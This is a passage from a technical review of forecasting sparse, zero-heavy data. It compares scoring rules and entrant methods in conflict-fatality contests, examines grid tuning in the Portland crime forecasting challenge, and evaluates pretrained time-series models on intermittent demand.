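A forecast based only on a cell's own history can do badly when fighting moves. For example, a cell might have 600 deaths in one month of the past year and none in the other 11 before the fighting moves away. The forecast then gives a 1/12 chance of 600 deaths, so the penalty for each quiet month is (1/12)² × 600 = 4.17, about nine times the average score of a cell. If the forecast also uses the past year of the eight neighbouring cells, all of them quiet, the chance falls to 1/108 and the penalty to 0.05. The neighbours now also have a 1/108 chance of 600 deaths, but the total penalty for the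 nine cells is only 0.46 a month. Pooling the cells spreads the risk over an area, which suits fighting that moves around.

The last-value benchmark had the same problem on a larger scale. Its CRPS for countries in 2023 was 679, compared with 54 for the zero forecast. A forecast that is too low can't score worse than the zero forecast, so this one must have been far too high because it carried an exceptionally deadly month forward for a whole year. Hegre and colleagues attribute the benchmark's poor results in 2021–2023 to surprise at new wars, but that can't explain 2023, since surprise would have made the forecast too low.

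### Why a proper score hardly separates forecasts for cells

Suppose a place has a chance p of s deaths in a month, and otherwise has none. A forecast gives a chance q to the s deaths. The expected CRPS is

s · ((1 − p) · q² + p · (1 − q)²) = s · (p − 2pq + q²)

This is lowest when q equals p, as it should be for a proper score, and it then equals s · p · (1 − p). The zero forecast scores s · p, so forecasting the true chance lowers the score by a fraction p. If the chance of 101 deaths is 1%, the true forecast scores 1.00 and the zero forecast 1.01. If the chance is 50%, the true forecast scores half as much as the zero forecast.

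A forecast that overstates the chance of deaths by more than a factor of two scores worse than a forecast of zero. With a 1% chance of 101 deaths, the organisers' forecast of 10% would score 1.82 on average. Uncertainty about the number of deaths reduces the possible gain further, so the gain is never more than p.

A forecaster can gain more by telling dangerous cells from safe ones. Suppose ten equal-sized violent events are expected each month across 1,000 cells. If every cell has a 1% chance of an event, even a forecast that uses the correct probabilities has a CRPS only 1% lower than an all-zero forecast. If 20 cells have a 50% chance and the others have none, a forecaster who knows which 20 can halve the CRPS. The benchmark that draws on all places doesn't distinguish dangerous places from safe ones, and its CRPS is only 1% lower than that of the all-zero forecast for countries and the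 same for cells.

Extreme events hide most of any remaining gain. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) entered the grid-cell contest with the model described in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* and compared it with the benchmarks year by year. The table shows the model's CRPS and how much lower it was than the zero forecast's.

| Year | CRPS, zero | CRPS, their model | Gain on CRPS | Gain on binned log score |
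|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 10% | 26% |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 12% | 30% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 11% | 31% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.925 | 2% | 29% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.127 | 1% | 30% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 4% | 29% |

The gain on the CRPS almost disappeared in 2021 and 2022, while the gain on the binned log score hardly changed. The zero forecast's errors show why. In 2021 they averaged 0.94 deaths, and their squares averaged about 81,800. The largest value in a set is at least the average square divided by the average, so one cell must have had at least 87,000 recorded deaths in one month, which is at least 59% of the year's deaths in all 157,320 cell-months. Such a large total may partly reflect how the records assign deaths from a wider area or a longer period. No model could be expected to forecast it, and it contributes almost the same amount to every model's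 score.

Mittermaier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99998 between their model's yearly CRPS and the number of deaths. A lower CRPS in one year than in another therefore mainly means that fewer people died, so CRPS is only comparable between forecasts for the same year.

The binned log score avoids this because every violent month counts about equally. On this score, the past-12-months benchmark did better than the all-zero forecast for cells, at 0.09 compared with 0.11, even though it did worse on the CRPS. Including a violent past month in the forecast worsens the log score only a little if the next month is quiet, and improves it a lot if the violence returns. The improvement was still much smaller than for countries, where the benchmark cut the score from 1.59 to 0.65.

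The log score is sensitive to the number of draws. Mittermaier and colleagues report a log score of about 0.86 for the past-12-months benchmark on cells, roughly ten times the organisers' figure. The organisers expand every forecast to 1,000 draws before adding the 11 artificial ones. With only 12 real draws, the artificial ones make up nearly half the total, so even a cell with no deaths in the past year gets only a 13/23 chance of no deaths. In a month without deaths, that forecast scores 0.82 instead of 0.01.

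### How entrants handled the zeros

Several teams separated the question of whether anyone dies from the question of how many, using the hurdle models described in the first section. Fritz, Dworschak and Mehrl's model for grid cells has three stages:

1. The first estimates the chance that a country has any deaths in the month.
2. The second estimates the chance that a particular cell has deaths if its country does.
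3. The third estimates the number of deaths in cells that have any, using a count distribution with the zero removed.

If a country has a 40% chance of deaths, and one of its cells has a 5% chance when the country has deaths, the cell's overall chance is 2%. The forecast gives zero deaths a 98% probability and spreads the other 2% over the positive counts. The first stage, which estimates the country's chance, is trained on country-months, 13% of which have deaths, compared with only 1% of cell-months. It can also lower the forecast risk for every cell of a peaceful country at once.

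Mittermaier and colleagues forecast deaths in two stages, both built from decision trees like those in the Walmart contest. The first stage estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell. They tuned it with a measure that ignores correctly predicted zeros, since almost any model predicts most zeros correctly. They trained the second stage only on cell-months with deaths, and it produces a distribution of positive counts. If the first stage estimates a 3% chance of deaths, the final forecast has 1,000 values, of which 30 are draws from the second stage and 970 are zeros.

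They chose this mixture over the usual method of multiplying the two outputs. Multiplying each positive draw by 3% would give fractions of a death and no exact zeros. The mixture also did better in their tests.

Separate models trained for six regions did slightly worse than a single model for all cells, and choosing the better of the two for each region gave about the same results as the single model. The regional models had less data to learn from, though each region had at least 1,000 cell-months with deaths.

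The entrants' methods for countries ranged from simple to elaborate. Drauz and Becker used evenly spaced quantiles of each country's recent death counts, an idea they had before the organisers added the much-like past-12-months benchmark. Bodentien and Rüter fitted a negative binomial distribution to each country's recent history. Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, modelled countries as moving between different states of conflict. Other teams used neural networks or topics extracted from news articles.

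### How much a small gain means

Mittermaier and colleagues' model had an average CRPS of about 0.436 over the six years, compared with 0.449 for a forecast of zero. To see whether such differences matter, they simulated forecasts for data with the same share of zeros, drawing the death counts from past values below 1,000. They began with near-perfect forecasts, centred on the actual count in every cell. Then they moved a growing share of the forecasts for violent cells to peaceful cells and put zeros in their place.

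For a year like 2018, the CRPS rose from 0.007 when all the forecasts were in the right cells to 0.172 when only 10% were. Each 10% of misplaced forecasts added about 0.018 for a year like 2018 and 0.027 for a year like 2023. The paper's model beat the best benchmark by 0.007 on average, about as much as it would gain by placing forecasts correctly in another 3–4% of the violent cells.

They conclude that the improvement is not due to chance. The simulation shows that a small difference can reflect a useful improvement, but it doesn't rule out that this difference arose by chance. The stronger evidence is that their model beat the zero forecast on the CRPS and the log score in all six years.

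They also ranked their model and five benchmarks within each country. Across all countries, their model came only fifth on the CRPS, because about half of the countries had no violence. The zero forecast is perfect for those countries, whereas the model always leaves a small chance of violence. Among country-years with deaths, their model had the best average rank, at 2.43, compared with 2.83 for the past 12 months with neighbours and 3.24 for the zero forecast.

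The second ranking should carry little weight because it keeps only the countries that turned out to have deaths, which nobody knows in advance. This favours any model that forecasts more violence, including one that forecasts too much. A fairer test would select countries by something known beforehand, such as deaths in the previous year.

The grid-cell forecasts identified dangerous places better than dangerous months, and often predicted a raised risk for a whole group of cells near a conflict when deaths occurred in only some of them. For one cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the forecast draws were zero before a month with many deaths. The contest scored each cell separately, so a model got no credit for having the right total across neighbouring cells. The first contest's near-miss score was designed for this situation, but the second contest did not use it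 as a main score.

*The geometry of conflict* notes that researchers still disagree about how to evaluate forecasts for grid cells, mainly because reports of events are uncertain. It calls for a separate study of which unit and which scores to use.

### Results for July 2024 to June 2025

As of February 2025, PRIO reported that the past-12-months benchmark led for both countries and grid cells. For countries, Randahl and Vegelius's model and a negative binomial model by Patrick Brandt were close behind. For grid cells, the models by Mittermaier and colleagues came closest.

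The contest ended in 2025, and PRIO published monthly and overall results on an online leaderboard. Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models ranked first of all contributions for grid cells over the full 12 months. This ranking may cover only the teams' entries, so it doesn't show whether the models beat the benchmark. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual project report, confirms that the contest ended but doesn't name a winner for countries.

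The benchmark's lead in February was based on only part of one year, and the scores for 2018–2023 show how much a single deadly month can change an average. The benchmark is still hard to beat at the country level. It uses only twelve past values and needs no training, so a complex model has to forecast better to justify the extra work.

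## Crime in Portland: forecasters who chose their own grid

In a 2017 contest to forecast crime in Portland, Oregon, every team drew its own grid, unlike in the conflict contests, where the organisers fixed the grid in advance. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, ran the contest and released data on five years of calls to the Portland police. Teams had to submit their forecasts by 28 February, before any of the calls they were forecasting had come in.

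The contest had four categories (burglary, car theft, street crime and all calls) and five periods, which all began on 1 March 2017 and lasted one week, two weeks, one month, two months or three months. For each of the 20 combinations, a team covered the city with cells of equal size and flagged the ones where it expected the most calls. Cells could be squares with sides of 250 to 600 feet, or other shapes of similar area. The flagged cells had to cover between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles in total, or 0.17–0.51% of the city's 147.71 square miles.

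Mohler and Porter (2017), in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, give the number of calls that came in:

| Category | First week | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 20 | 268 |
| Car theft | 71 | 805 |
| Street crime | 629 | 8,480 |
| All calls | 3,876 | 55,744 |

Portland divides into about 65,900 of the smallest cells, so at least 99.97% of them had no burglary in the first week. A forecast of zero everywhere would have had a tiny error, but it could not compete here because it flags no cells.

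### Two scores on a small map

The prediction accuracy index (PAI) divides the share of crimes caught by the share of the area flagged. If n of the N crimes fall in the flagged area a, and the whole city has area A, then

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

Flagging cells at random gives a PAI of 1 on average. The prediction efficiency index (PEI) compares the catch with the largest possible catch, n*, for the same flagged area on the same grid:

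PEI = n / n*

Suppose a town has 16 cells and 10 crimes:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One forecaster flags B2, C1, D1 and A4, which cover a quarter of the town, and 6 crimes occur there. The PAI is 0.6/0.25 = 2.4. The four cells with the most crimes have 9 in total, so the PEI is 6/9 = 0.67.

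A second forecaster divides the same town into four large blocks and flags the top-left one, also a quarter of the town. It holds 4 crimes, so the PAI is only 1.6. But no other block holds more than 4, so the PEI is a perfect 1. The second forecast catches two fewer crimes in an equal area and gets the higher PEI, because the PEI compares a forecast only with others on its own grid.

The PAI depends on how much of the town a forecaster flags. Flagging B2 alone catches only 4 crimes, but the PAI rises to 0.4/0.0625 = 6.4.

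Mohler and Porter argue that PAI and PEI are equivalent in practice, because a police force can patrol only a fixed number of hotspots. That is true if everyone uses the same cells, but teams in the contest could choose their own. Bogucki, Milczek and Miziuła found in *A simple crime hotspot forecasting algorithm* that many small cells gave the best PAI and a few large ones the best PEI. They couldn't optimise both scores with one grid, so they tossed a coin in each of the 20 categories to decide which to aim for.

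Hunt (2018), in *NIJ's Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, reports that among all 62 entries, those with smaller cells had a higher PAI, but cell size made no visible difference to the PEI.

### Fitting the grid to the score

Mohler and Porter entered as the team PASDA and aimed only at the PAI. They kept the cell area at the smallest size allowed and treated the cell's height, the position of the grid and its angle as three more numbers to tune. For each grid, their program did the following:

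1. It counted past crimes in every cell.
2. It trained a model to predict which cells would have the most crimes.
3. It flagged the top cells and calculated the PAI on a later period.
4. It adjusted the height, position and angle to raise the PAI, and started again.

They tested grids and models on spring 2016 and used the best of each for the contest. Their comparison of tuned grids with a fixed one, using the same type of model, shows the gain:

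| Category | PAI, fixed grid | PAI, tuned grid |
|---|---|---|
| Street crime | 78.8 | 85.0 |
| Burglary | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| Car theft | 32.6 | 34.9 |
| All calls | 59.1 | 61.3 |

The gain for burglary is the largest in relative terms, but with 268 burglaries in three months it amounts to about two extra burglaries. PASDA won 9 of the 20 PAI categories in the large business division, and four when all three divisions were ranked together.

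Bogucki and two colleagues, who entered as Codilime, used a much simpler model so that they could try more grids. It adds up the past crimes in each cell, giving less weight to older ones and extra weight to those on the same days of the year. Each crime also adds a little weight at eight points around it, some of which may fall in neighbouring cells. The team searched over the cells' height, width and position, as well as the weights.

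Their entry won eight of the 40 prizes for large businesses, and seven of the winning forecasts were also the best across all divisions. For all calls, its PAI was 3–5% higher than Mohler and Porter's over one week, one month and three months. But the two teams used different grids as well as different models, so Bogucki and colleagues couldn't tell whether the grid or the models explained their success.

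The third leading team, Kernel Glitches, won nine prizes, most of them for the PEI. In *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*, Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018) measured how much the grid had contributed. Rotating it added 0.029 to the PEI on average, and changing the cells' dimensions added 0.019. Their full model scored 0.16 higher than a standard crime map, which spreads each past crime over its surroundings. For this team, the grid mattered much less than the forecasting method. The best cells were sometimes the smallest squares allowed and sometimes the largest, which doesn't fit the idea that the PEI always favours large cells.

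The contest rules still required a regular grid. *Learning to rank spatio-temporal event hotspots* (Mohler, Porter and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect of dropping that rule with a map of 16 cells and four crimes, each in a different cell. Flagging two cells can catch at most two crimes, for a PAI of 4. If the two squares can be anywhere on the map, each can cover two crimes, and the PAI doubles to 8.

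They then reran the contest with non-overlapping cells that could be placed anywhere and at any of four angles. For street crime over three months, the PAI was 100.6, compared with 87.0 for their winning entry. Many of the new cells lay along Portland's diagonal streets. The outcomes for the test period were already public when they ran this test. Mohler is also a co-founder of PredPol, which sells crime forecasts to police forces.

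### From a good score to a useful patrol

A PAI of 87 means that the flagged cells had 87 times as many street-crime calls per unit of area as the whole city. Mohler and Porter flagged about 112 cells, which had 1,253 calls in 92 days, an average of one call per cell every eight days. For burglary, the PAI over three months was 17.6, but the flagged cells had only 8 burglaries, an average of one per cell every three and a half years. An officer sent to one of those cells would almost never find a burglary in progress.

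Wheeler (2019), in *Plotting Predictive Crime Curves*, raises the same doubt about homicide. The forecasts do better than chance, but covering a substantial share of the homicides takes many areas. Mohler and Porter suggest also reporting precision, the share of flagged cells that have a crime each day, because false alarms can make officers lose confidence in the forecasts.

With so few events, luck can decide the ranking. A team that flagged 0.17% of the city at random would have a 3% chance of catching at least one of the 20 burglaries in the first week, and catching one would give it a PAI of 29.5. Mohler and Porter's model caught one. Over two weeks, one of their two models caught two burglaries and the other caught one, so the first had twice the PAI. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge* results page, four students tied on both scores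 for the one-week and two-week burglary forecasts, probably because none of them caught anything. Bogucki and colleagues attribute their own burglary win to luck.

Searching through thousands of settings makes this worse, because some will do well by chance. In Flaxman and colleagues' search, 44% of the settings for one-week burglary forecasts and 41% of those for car theft had a PEI of zero on past data. They see these zeros as a reason to search thoroughly. As a check, they made 13 successive one-week forecasts with the settings chosen for the first week, and found little sign that the settings suited only that week.

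Some of the gain from tuning may also come from how the police record addresses. Bogucki and colleagues noticed that officers often assign every call from a large shop or a shelter to a single point near its entrance. Moving a grid line by a few feet can put two such points in one cell, which raises the score without changing where a patrol should go. Cells that follow a diagonal street are more useful, since officers patrol along streets. For a similar reason, *A research note on the methodological and theoretical considerations* (Drawve and Wooditch, 2019) proposes dividing by the length of street flagged instead of the area.

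Hunt, who works at the National Institute of Justice, warns police departments that switching to smaller cells can raise the PAI even if their patrol strategy has not improved. He advises keeping the cell size constant when comparing strategies over time, and suggests a version of the PAI that adjusts for cell size. Researchers have proposed other corrections, but Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020) found no consensus on which measure to use. *A Discussion of Current Crime Forecasting Indices* (White, Hunt and Green, 2023) recommends using the existing indices alongside other measures.

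### Neural networks that forecast zero everywhere

The Portland teams mostly used simple counts, regressions or decision trees. Neural networks have an additional problem with sparse grids. A convolutional network, the type commonly used for images, treats each hour's map of counts as a picture. It passes a small filter, such as a block of 3 × 3 weights, over the map and uses the same weights at every cell, so it can learn a pattern in one place and apply it elsewhere. But if nearly every cell is empty, training can push all the shared weights to zero, and the network then forecasts zero everywhere.

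Wang, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Crime Forecasting and Its Ternarization*, reported this failure with crimes in Los Angeles. Their cells were about 17.8 km², some 3,000 times the size of the smallest Portland cells, but the data were sparse because the periods were only an hour long. An average cell had about one crime every 11 hours.

They tried two remedies. They interpolated between neighbouring cells, which doubled the number of cells in each direction and smoothed out isolated counts. They also smoothed the series in time by replacing the hourly counts with running totals of crimes since midnight. The table gives the RMSE on the running totals for their largest networks.

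| Input | Shared weights | No shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| No interpolation | 1.83 | 0.397 |
| Interpolation in space | 0.323 | 0.397 |
| Interpolation in space and time | 0.207 | 0.379 |

The network with shared weights went from worst to best. The network without them never collapsed, which supports the explanation that sharing caused the collapse. Squared error doesn't reward forecasts of zero on data like these, so the collapse was a failure of training, unlike the zero forecasts that absolute error encourages. The remedy increased the largest network's training time from three hours to 29.

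Wang and colleagues also compared hourly forecasts for one busy cell, which had crimes in 131 hours of a two-week test. The network's RMSE was 0.66, compared with 1.21 for ARIMA and 1.57 for the historical average at that hour. They didn't test a forecast of zero for every hour. If crimes in that cell arrived at random, that forecast's RMSE would have been about 0.86, better than ARIMA and the historical average but worse than the network.

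A year later, members of the same group replaced the grid with a graph, a set of places joined by links. In *Graph-Based Deep Modeling and Real Time Forecasting of Sparse Spatio-Temporal Data*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2018) used postal-code areas as the places and linked one area to another if crimes in the first tended to raise the rate in the second soon afterwards. Each place and each link had its own small neural network, so no single filter had to fit the whole city.

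This remedy is partly aggregation. They kept only areas with more than 1,000 crimes over the whole period. This left 96 areas in Los Angeles and 50 in Chicago, and still covered over 95% of crimes. Even the remaining Chicago area with the fewest crimes averaged more than one every nine hours. They also kept the running totals, because hourly counts were still sparse.

### Half-day forecasts in four cities

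In a September 2025 study, *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli instead combined small cells with short periods. They forecast crime 12 hours ahead in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, in cells of 0.077 square miles (0.2 km²). Between 98.0% and 99.4% of the values were zero, depending on the city.

They dealt with the zeros in two ways. First, they replaced each count with whether any crime occurred, since few cells had more than one in 12 hours. Second, they cut the maps into random windows of 16 × 16 cells and discarded those with almost no crime. They also discarded these windows from the test data, so the results don't show how many false alarms the network would raise on quiet nights.

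Their network, which combines shared filters with a memory of earlier periods, used past crimes, census data, and mobile phone records of visits to shops and other places. They scored it on recall (the share of cells with a crime that it flagged), precision (the share of flagged cells that had a crime), and the F1 score, which combines the two. For all crimes together, recall was above 65% in every city, but precision was below 10%.

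If 1% of cells have a crime, a recall of 65% and a precision of 8% mean that the network flagged about 8% of all cells, 16 times the largest share allowed in Portland. It flagged cells that it gave more than a 50% chance of a crime, yet fewer than one in ten of them had one. Its outputs are therefore much too high to use as probabilities, and adding them up would greatly overstate the number of crimes.

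Albors Zumel and colleagues also calculated the scores counting a false alarm as correct if a crime occurred in an adjacent cell, which raised precision to about 50%. They argue that this version is more relevant to patrols, because an officer can walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes. But it counts eight flagged cells around a single crime as eight successes, so it rewards flagging whole neighbourhoods.

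Forecasts were best for all crimes together, worse for violent crimes alone and worst for property crimes, the sparsest group. The forecasters expect more false alarms if the cells are made even smaller, and they warn that sending police to every cell the network flags could lead to overpolicing of some areas.

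## Pretrained forecasting models on sparse series

The neural networks in the crime studies learned from the records of the cities they forecast. A pretrained forecasting model can forecast new series without further training. Google's TimesFM and one of Amazon's Chronos models forecast too low for the spare-parts contractor, and stock based on their forecasts filled few complete orders. Two 2026 studies trace part of the problem to the single number that many of these models output.

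### What the models output

Most pretrained models output quantiles. The 80% quantile is the number that the outcome should stay at or below 80% of the time. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, gives nine quantiles for each future period, at levels from 10% to 90%. Its point forecast is the 50% quantile, or median, which minimizes expected absolute error.

The median count is zero whenever an event is less than 50% likely. Suppose the chance of an overdose call is 1% on Tuesday and 49% on Saturday. The median is zero on both days, so a correct median forecast gives an ambulance service no reason to put the extra crew on Saturday.

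The mean does separate the two days, because it equals the chance of an event times the average event size. But it combines these two factors, so a 10% chance of ten units and a 50% chance of two units both have a mean of one.

### Ranking periods by the chance of an event

Some decisions depend only on whether anything happens. For example, an inspection or a staffed shift costs the same whether it deals with one event or five. *When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether the forecasts of 12 pretrained models can rank future periods by their chance of an event, using the five sparse data sets in the table below. Each test gave a model a year of daily values or two weeks of hourly values, then ranked the next 64 periods by the model's point forecasts.

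They scored the rankings by average precision. To calculate it, go down the ranking and, at each period that had an event, note the share of periods so far that had one. Average precision (AP) is the mean of those shares. It depends on how common events are, so they corrected it for chance:

skill = (AP − expected AP of a random order) / (1 − expected AP of a random order)

A random order has an expected skill of 0 and a perfect ranking has a skill of 1. Suppose two of four days have an event, and a forecast ranks them first and third. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the AP is their mean, 0.83. A random order of these four days has an average AP of 0.68, so the skill is 0.15/0.32, or about 0.48. Croston's method and TSB forecast the same value for every future period, so all periods tie and their skill is 0.

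The benchmark was therefore a simple pattern from the series' own past, such as the average for each weekday or hour, or a ranking that puts earlier or later periods first. The researchers chose the best of these patterns on separate data. The last two columns of the table show how much skill the best pretrained forecast and the best classifier (described in the next subsection) added to this benchmark.

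| Data | Zero share | Benchmark skill | Best forecast adds | Best classifier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon purchases per customer, daily | 88% | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Favorita grocery sales, daily | 46% | 0.103 | 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Walmart sales, daily | 64% | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| New York taxi pickups, hourly | 74% | 0.185 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 66% | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.057 |

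No model added more than 0.031, even though picking the best of 12 on the test data biases the result in the models' favor. The models did even worse on a second score, also corrected for chance, which measures how often a period with an event ranks above one without. On that score, the median of the 12 models fell below the benchmark on all five data sets.

In the Walmart windows, the eight days that the best pretrained forecast ranked highest included an average of 3.16 days with a sale, compared with 3.18 for the benchmark, 2.87 for a random order and 7.37 for a perfect ranking. No method could fully close the gap to a perfect ranking, because if a product is equally likely to sell on every day, no forecast can rank the days better than chance.

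### What a classifier and an average can recover

A model's internal calculations may hold more information about events than its point forecast does. To test this, Schoess and von Wangenheim kept the weights of six of the models fixed and took the numbers each network computes just before its output step. They trained a logistic regression on these numbers to predict which periods would have an event. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

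The classifier ranked periods better than the same model's forecast in 29 of 30 pairings of model and data set. The exception was one model on the Amazon purchases, where no method had much skill.

The comparison is a little unfair, because only the classifier learned from examples of events. The researchers therefore added three controls:

- They trained the same classifier directly on the past values, without any pretrained model. The version with the pretrained model did better in 22 of 30 pairings.
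- They trained LightGBM, the decision-tree program from the Walmart contest, on the past values. The best classifiers beat it on three of the five data sets, by at most 0.012.
- They replaced each model's learned weights with random ones. The learned weights did better in 26 of 30 pairings, but for a model called Timer, random weights did better on three data sets and slightly better on a fourth.

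On the Wikipedia data, LightGBM had a skill of 0.177, compared with 0.073 for the best classifier. But 68% of the zeros in the scored windows were missing records that the data set stores as zeros, so LightGBM may partly have learned when records go missing. In the few windows without missing values, its median lead over the classifiers shrank from 0.115 to 0.039.

A simpler remedy is to average a model's nine quantiles instead of taking the middle one. Like the rescaling of Chronos-2 in the spare-parts study, this requires no training. For the seven models that report a median, averaging clearly improved the ranking in 27 of 35 cases and raised the largest gain over the benchmark from 0.031 to 0.057. On the Walmart and taxi data, the best averaged forecast beat most of the classifiers.

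Averaging the quantiles works because the upper quantiles still differ where the medians are equal. If an event has a 49% chance, the correct quantiles from 60% to 90% are positive, whereas with a 1% chance all nine are zero. But all nine are also zero with a 9% chance, so their average can't distinguish it from a 1% chance. This may be why averaging clearly helped only four of the seven models on the Amazon purchases, the sparsest data, and made one significantly worse. On the Wikipedia page views, it clearly helped only two.

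The researchers also tried to estimate the chance of an event from the quantiles, by interpolating to find the level at which the forecast rises above zero. This estimate ranked periods worse than the point forecast did in 48 of 50 cases. It gives the same top score to every period whose 10% quantile is above zero, so it can't rank those periods against each other.

The use of median forecasts explains only part of the poor results. Outside the Amazon data, median forecasts were close to zero for all 64 periods in 11–54% of windows. The other five models, which report an average of random draws or their own point forecast, were close to zero for all 64 periods in at most 2% of windows, but they did not improve on the benchmark any more than the models with median forecasts did.

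These tests cover only windows that had both events and zeros, so the scores don't show whether a model would detect that a product is about to stop selling altogether. They also don't show whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, which a stock planner needs to know.

Standard benchmarks would not have revealed much of this because they contain few sparse windows. In GIFT-Eval, a common benchmark for pretrained models, 24% of forecast windows are at least 40% zeros, and in BOOM only 1.6% are. GIFT-Eval also scales its main score by the size of the values. Windows with at least 80% zeros make up 12% of its windows but only about 0.3% of the total size of the values, so errors on them usually have little effect on a model's score.

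### TimesFM-3 and the zero forecast

*Foundation or Formula?* compares TimesFM-3 with older methods on simulated series, which can't have been in the model's training data. One of the nine simulated processes is intermittent, with a 30% chance of demand in each period, independent of earlier periods. Each demand is for one unit plus a Poisson-distributed number of units with a mean of 4. The researchers simulated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 periods, and forecast the next 12 periods.

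A forecast of zero had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22–27% lower than that of the best general-purpose method, and it also beat six methods for intermittent demand, including Croston's, Syntetos-Boylan and TSB.

The table gives the range of each score over the four lengths. "Past values" uses the mean of all earlier values in the series as the point forecast and their quantiles as the predictive distribution.

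| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | 0.288–0.325 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | 0.288–0.325 |
| Past values | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | 0.282–0.314 |
| Syntetos-Boylan | 0.921–1.025 | 0.694–0.763 | |
| ARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 | 0.341–0.380 |

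TimesFM-3's median forecast was nearly as biased as the zero forecast. It also led to almost the same persistent shortages on periods in stock, a measure that treats forecasts as deliveries to an imaginary store. Averaging the model's quantiles removed nearly all of the bias and brought its RMSSE level with that of the best of the older methods, but raised its MASE to about 1.4 times that of the zero forecast. The earlier formula gives this ratio for the true mean of a series with 70% zeros. Four other pretrained models behaved similarly.

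A second version of the simulation varied the chance of demand from 10% to 60%. For each increase of about 14 percentage points, TimesFM-3's MASE rose by about 40% relative to ARIMA's. Its advantage over ARIMA was therefore largest when demand was rarest, as expected if the advantage came from forecasting close to zero.

### Scoring the whole distribution

The last column of the table uses the pinball loss, which scores one quantile at a time. If τ is the level of the quantile, q the forecast and y the outcome,

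pinball loss = τ · (y − q) if y is at or above q

pinball loss = (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y is below q

If the forecast 90% quantile is 6 units and demand is zero, the pinball loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. If demand is 9, the loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The loss per unit at this level is nine times as large for a shortfall as for an excess, so the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is the true 90% quantile. At the 50% level, the loss is half the absolute error. *Foundation or Formula?* averages the loss over the nine quantiles and divides it by the same denominator as the MASE. The pinball loss averaged over all levels is half the CRPS, the main score in the second conflict contest.

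On pinball loss, TimesFM-3 was about 15% better than ARIMA and the other general-purpose methods, but those methods assume normally distributed errors and so give some probability to negative demand. The quantiles of past values and iETS, an exponential smoothing model for intermittent demand, both did slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. iETS scored 0.283–0.306. For 791 of 797 series, the selected iETS model had a constant probability of demand, so its predictive distribution was close to that of the past values.

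The differences are small because this score also leaves little room to improve on forecasting zero when data are sparse. A forecast of zero at all nine quantile levels scores half the MASE of the zero forecast, or 0.334–0.359, about as good as ARIMA. With 70% zeros, the correct quantile is zero at seven of the nine levels, so only the top two can separate a good forecast from a bad one. For this process, even forecasting the true distribution would score only 16% lower than forecasting zero at every level.

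The simulation favours past values, because a process that never changes is best forecast from its whole history. Real demand rises, falls and stops.

### Count models on real data

Damato and colleagues compared 11 probabilistic models for intermittent series on the four real data sets from the earlier table of demand categories. Each model learns only from the series it forecasts, so none is pretrained. They measured the RMSSE of the mean and the pinball loss at five quantile levels from 50% to 99.5%. They left out lower levels because those quantiles are zero for most series and models.

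Their own model, TWEES, combines exponential smoothing with the Tweedie distribution from the Walmart section. It smooths average demand and the chance of demand separately, so that a part can sell less often without each sale getting smaller. The other winners in the table are of four kinds:

- a negative binomial distribution, with a mean that follows the data by smoothing or by Bayesian updating
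- a fixed distribution, the best-fitting of five candidates
- past values, as in the simulation
- bootstrapping from past demands

| Data | Zero share | Lowest RMSSE | Lowest loss at 50% | Lowest loss at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts, monthly | 22% | Past values and fixed distribution | Fixed distribution | Bayesian negative binomial |
| Pasta, daily | 24% | Smoothed negative binomial | Smoothed negative binomial | Fixed distribution |
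| Walmart, daily | 51% | TWEES | Bayesian negative binomial | Bootstrapping |
| Royal Air Force parts, monthly | 90% | TWEES | Seven models tied | Bootstrapping |

The zeros also explain the tie on the Royal Air Force (RAF) parts. Seven of the 11 models had the same loss at the 50% level, 0.316, and an eighth had 0.317. With 90% zeros, the median is zero for nearly every part, so these models almost certainly made the same forecast and the score could not distinguish them. At the 99.5% level, the same seven had losses from 0.209 to 0.241. This comparison is more useful because a depot needs a high quantile forecast if it is to run out only rarely.

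A model's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of score. On the RAF parts, an ARMA model (a relative of ARIMA) with normally distributed errors had an RMSSE within 0.001 of the best but ranked tenth of 11 at the 50% level, with a loss of 0.536. The median of a normal distribution equals its mean, so the model's median forecast was above zero in months when the correct median was zero.

Past values came within 0.001 of the best RMSSE on the RAF parts too, but on the Walmart data their RMSSE was 8% higher than that of TWEES. The Walmart series run for more than five years, and a product's sales can change a lot in that time. A model that gives equal weight to every past day adjusts slowly to such changes. The good results for past values in the TimesFM-3 simulation therefore probably carry over to very sparse or short series, but not to long ones whose level changes.

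### Gradient boosting on the Royal Air Force parts

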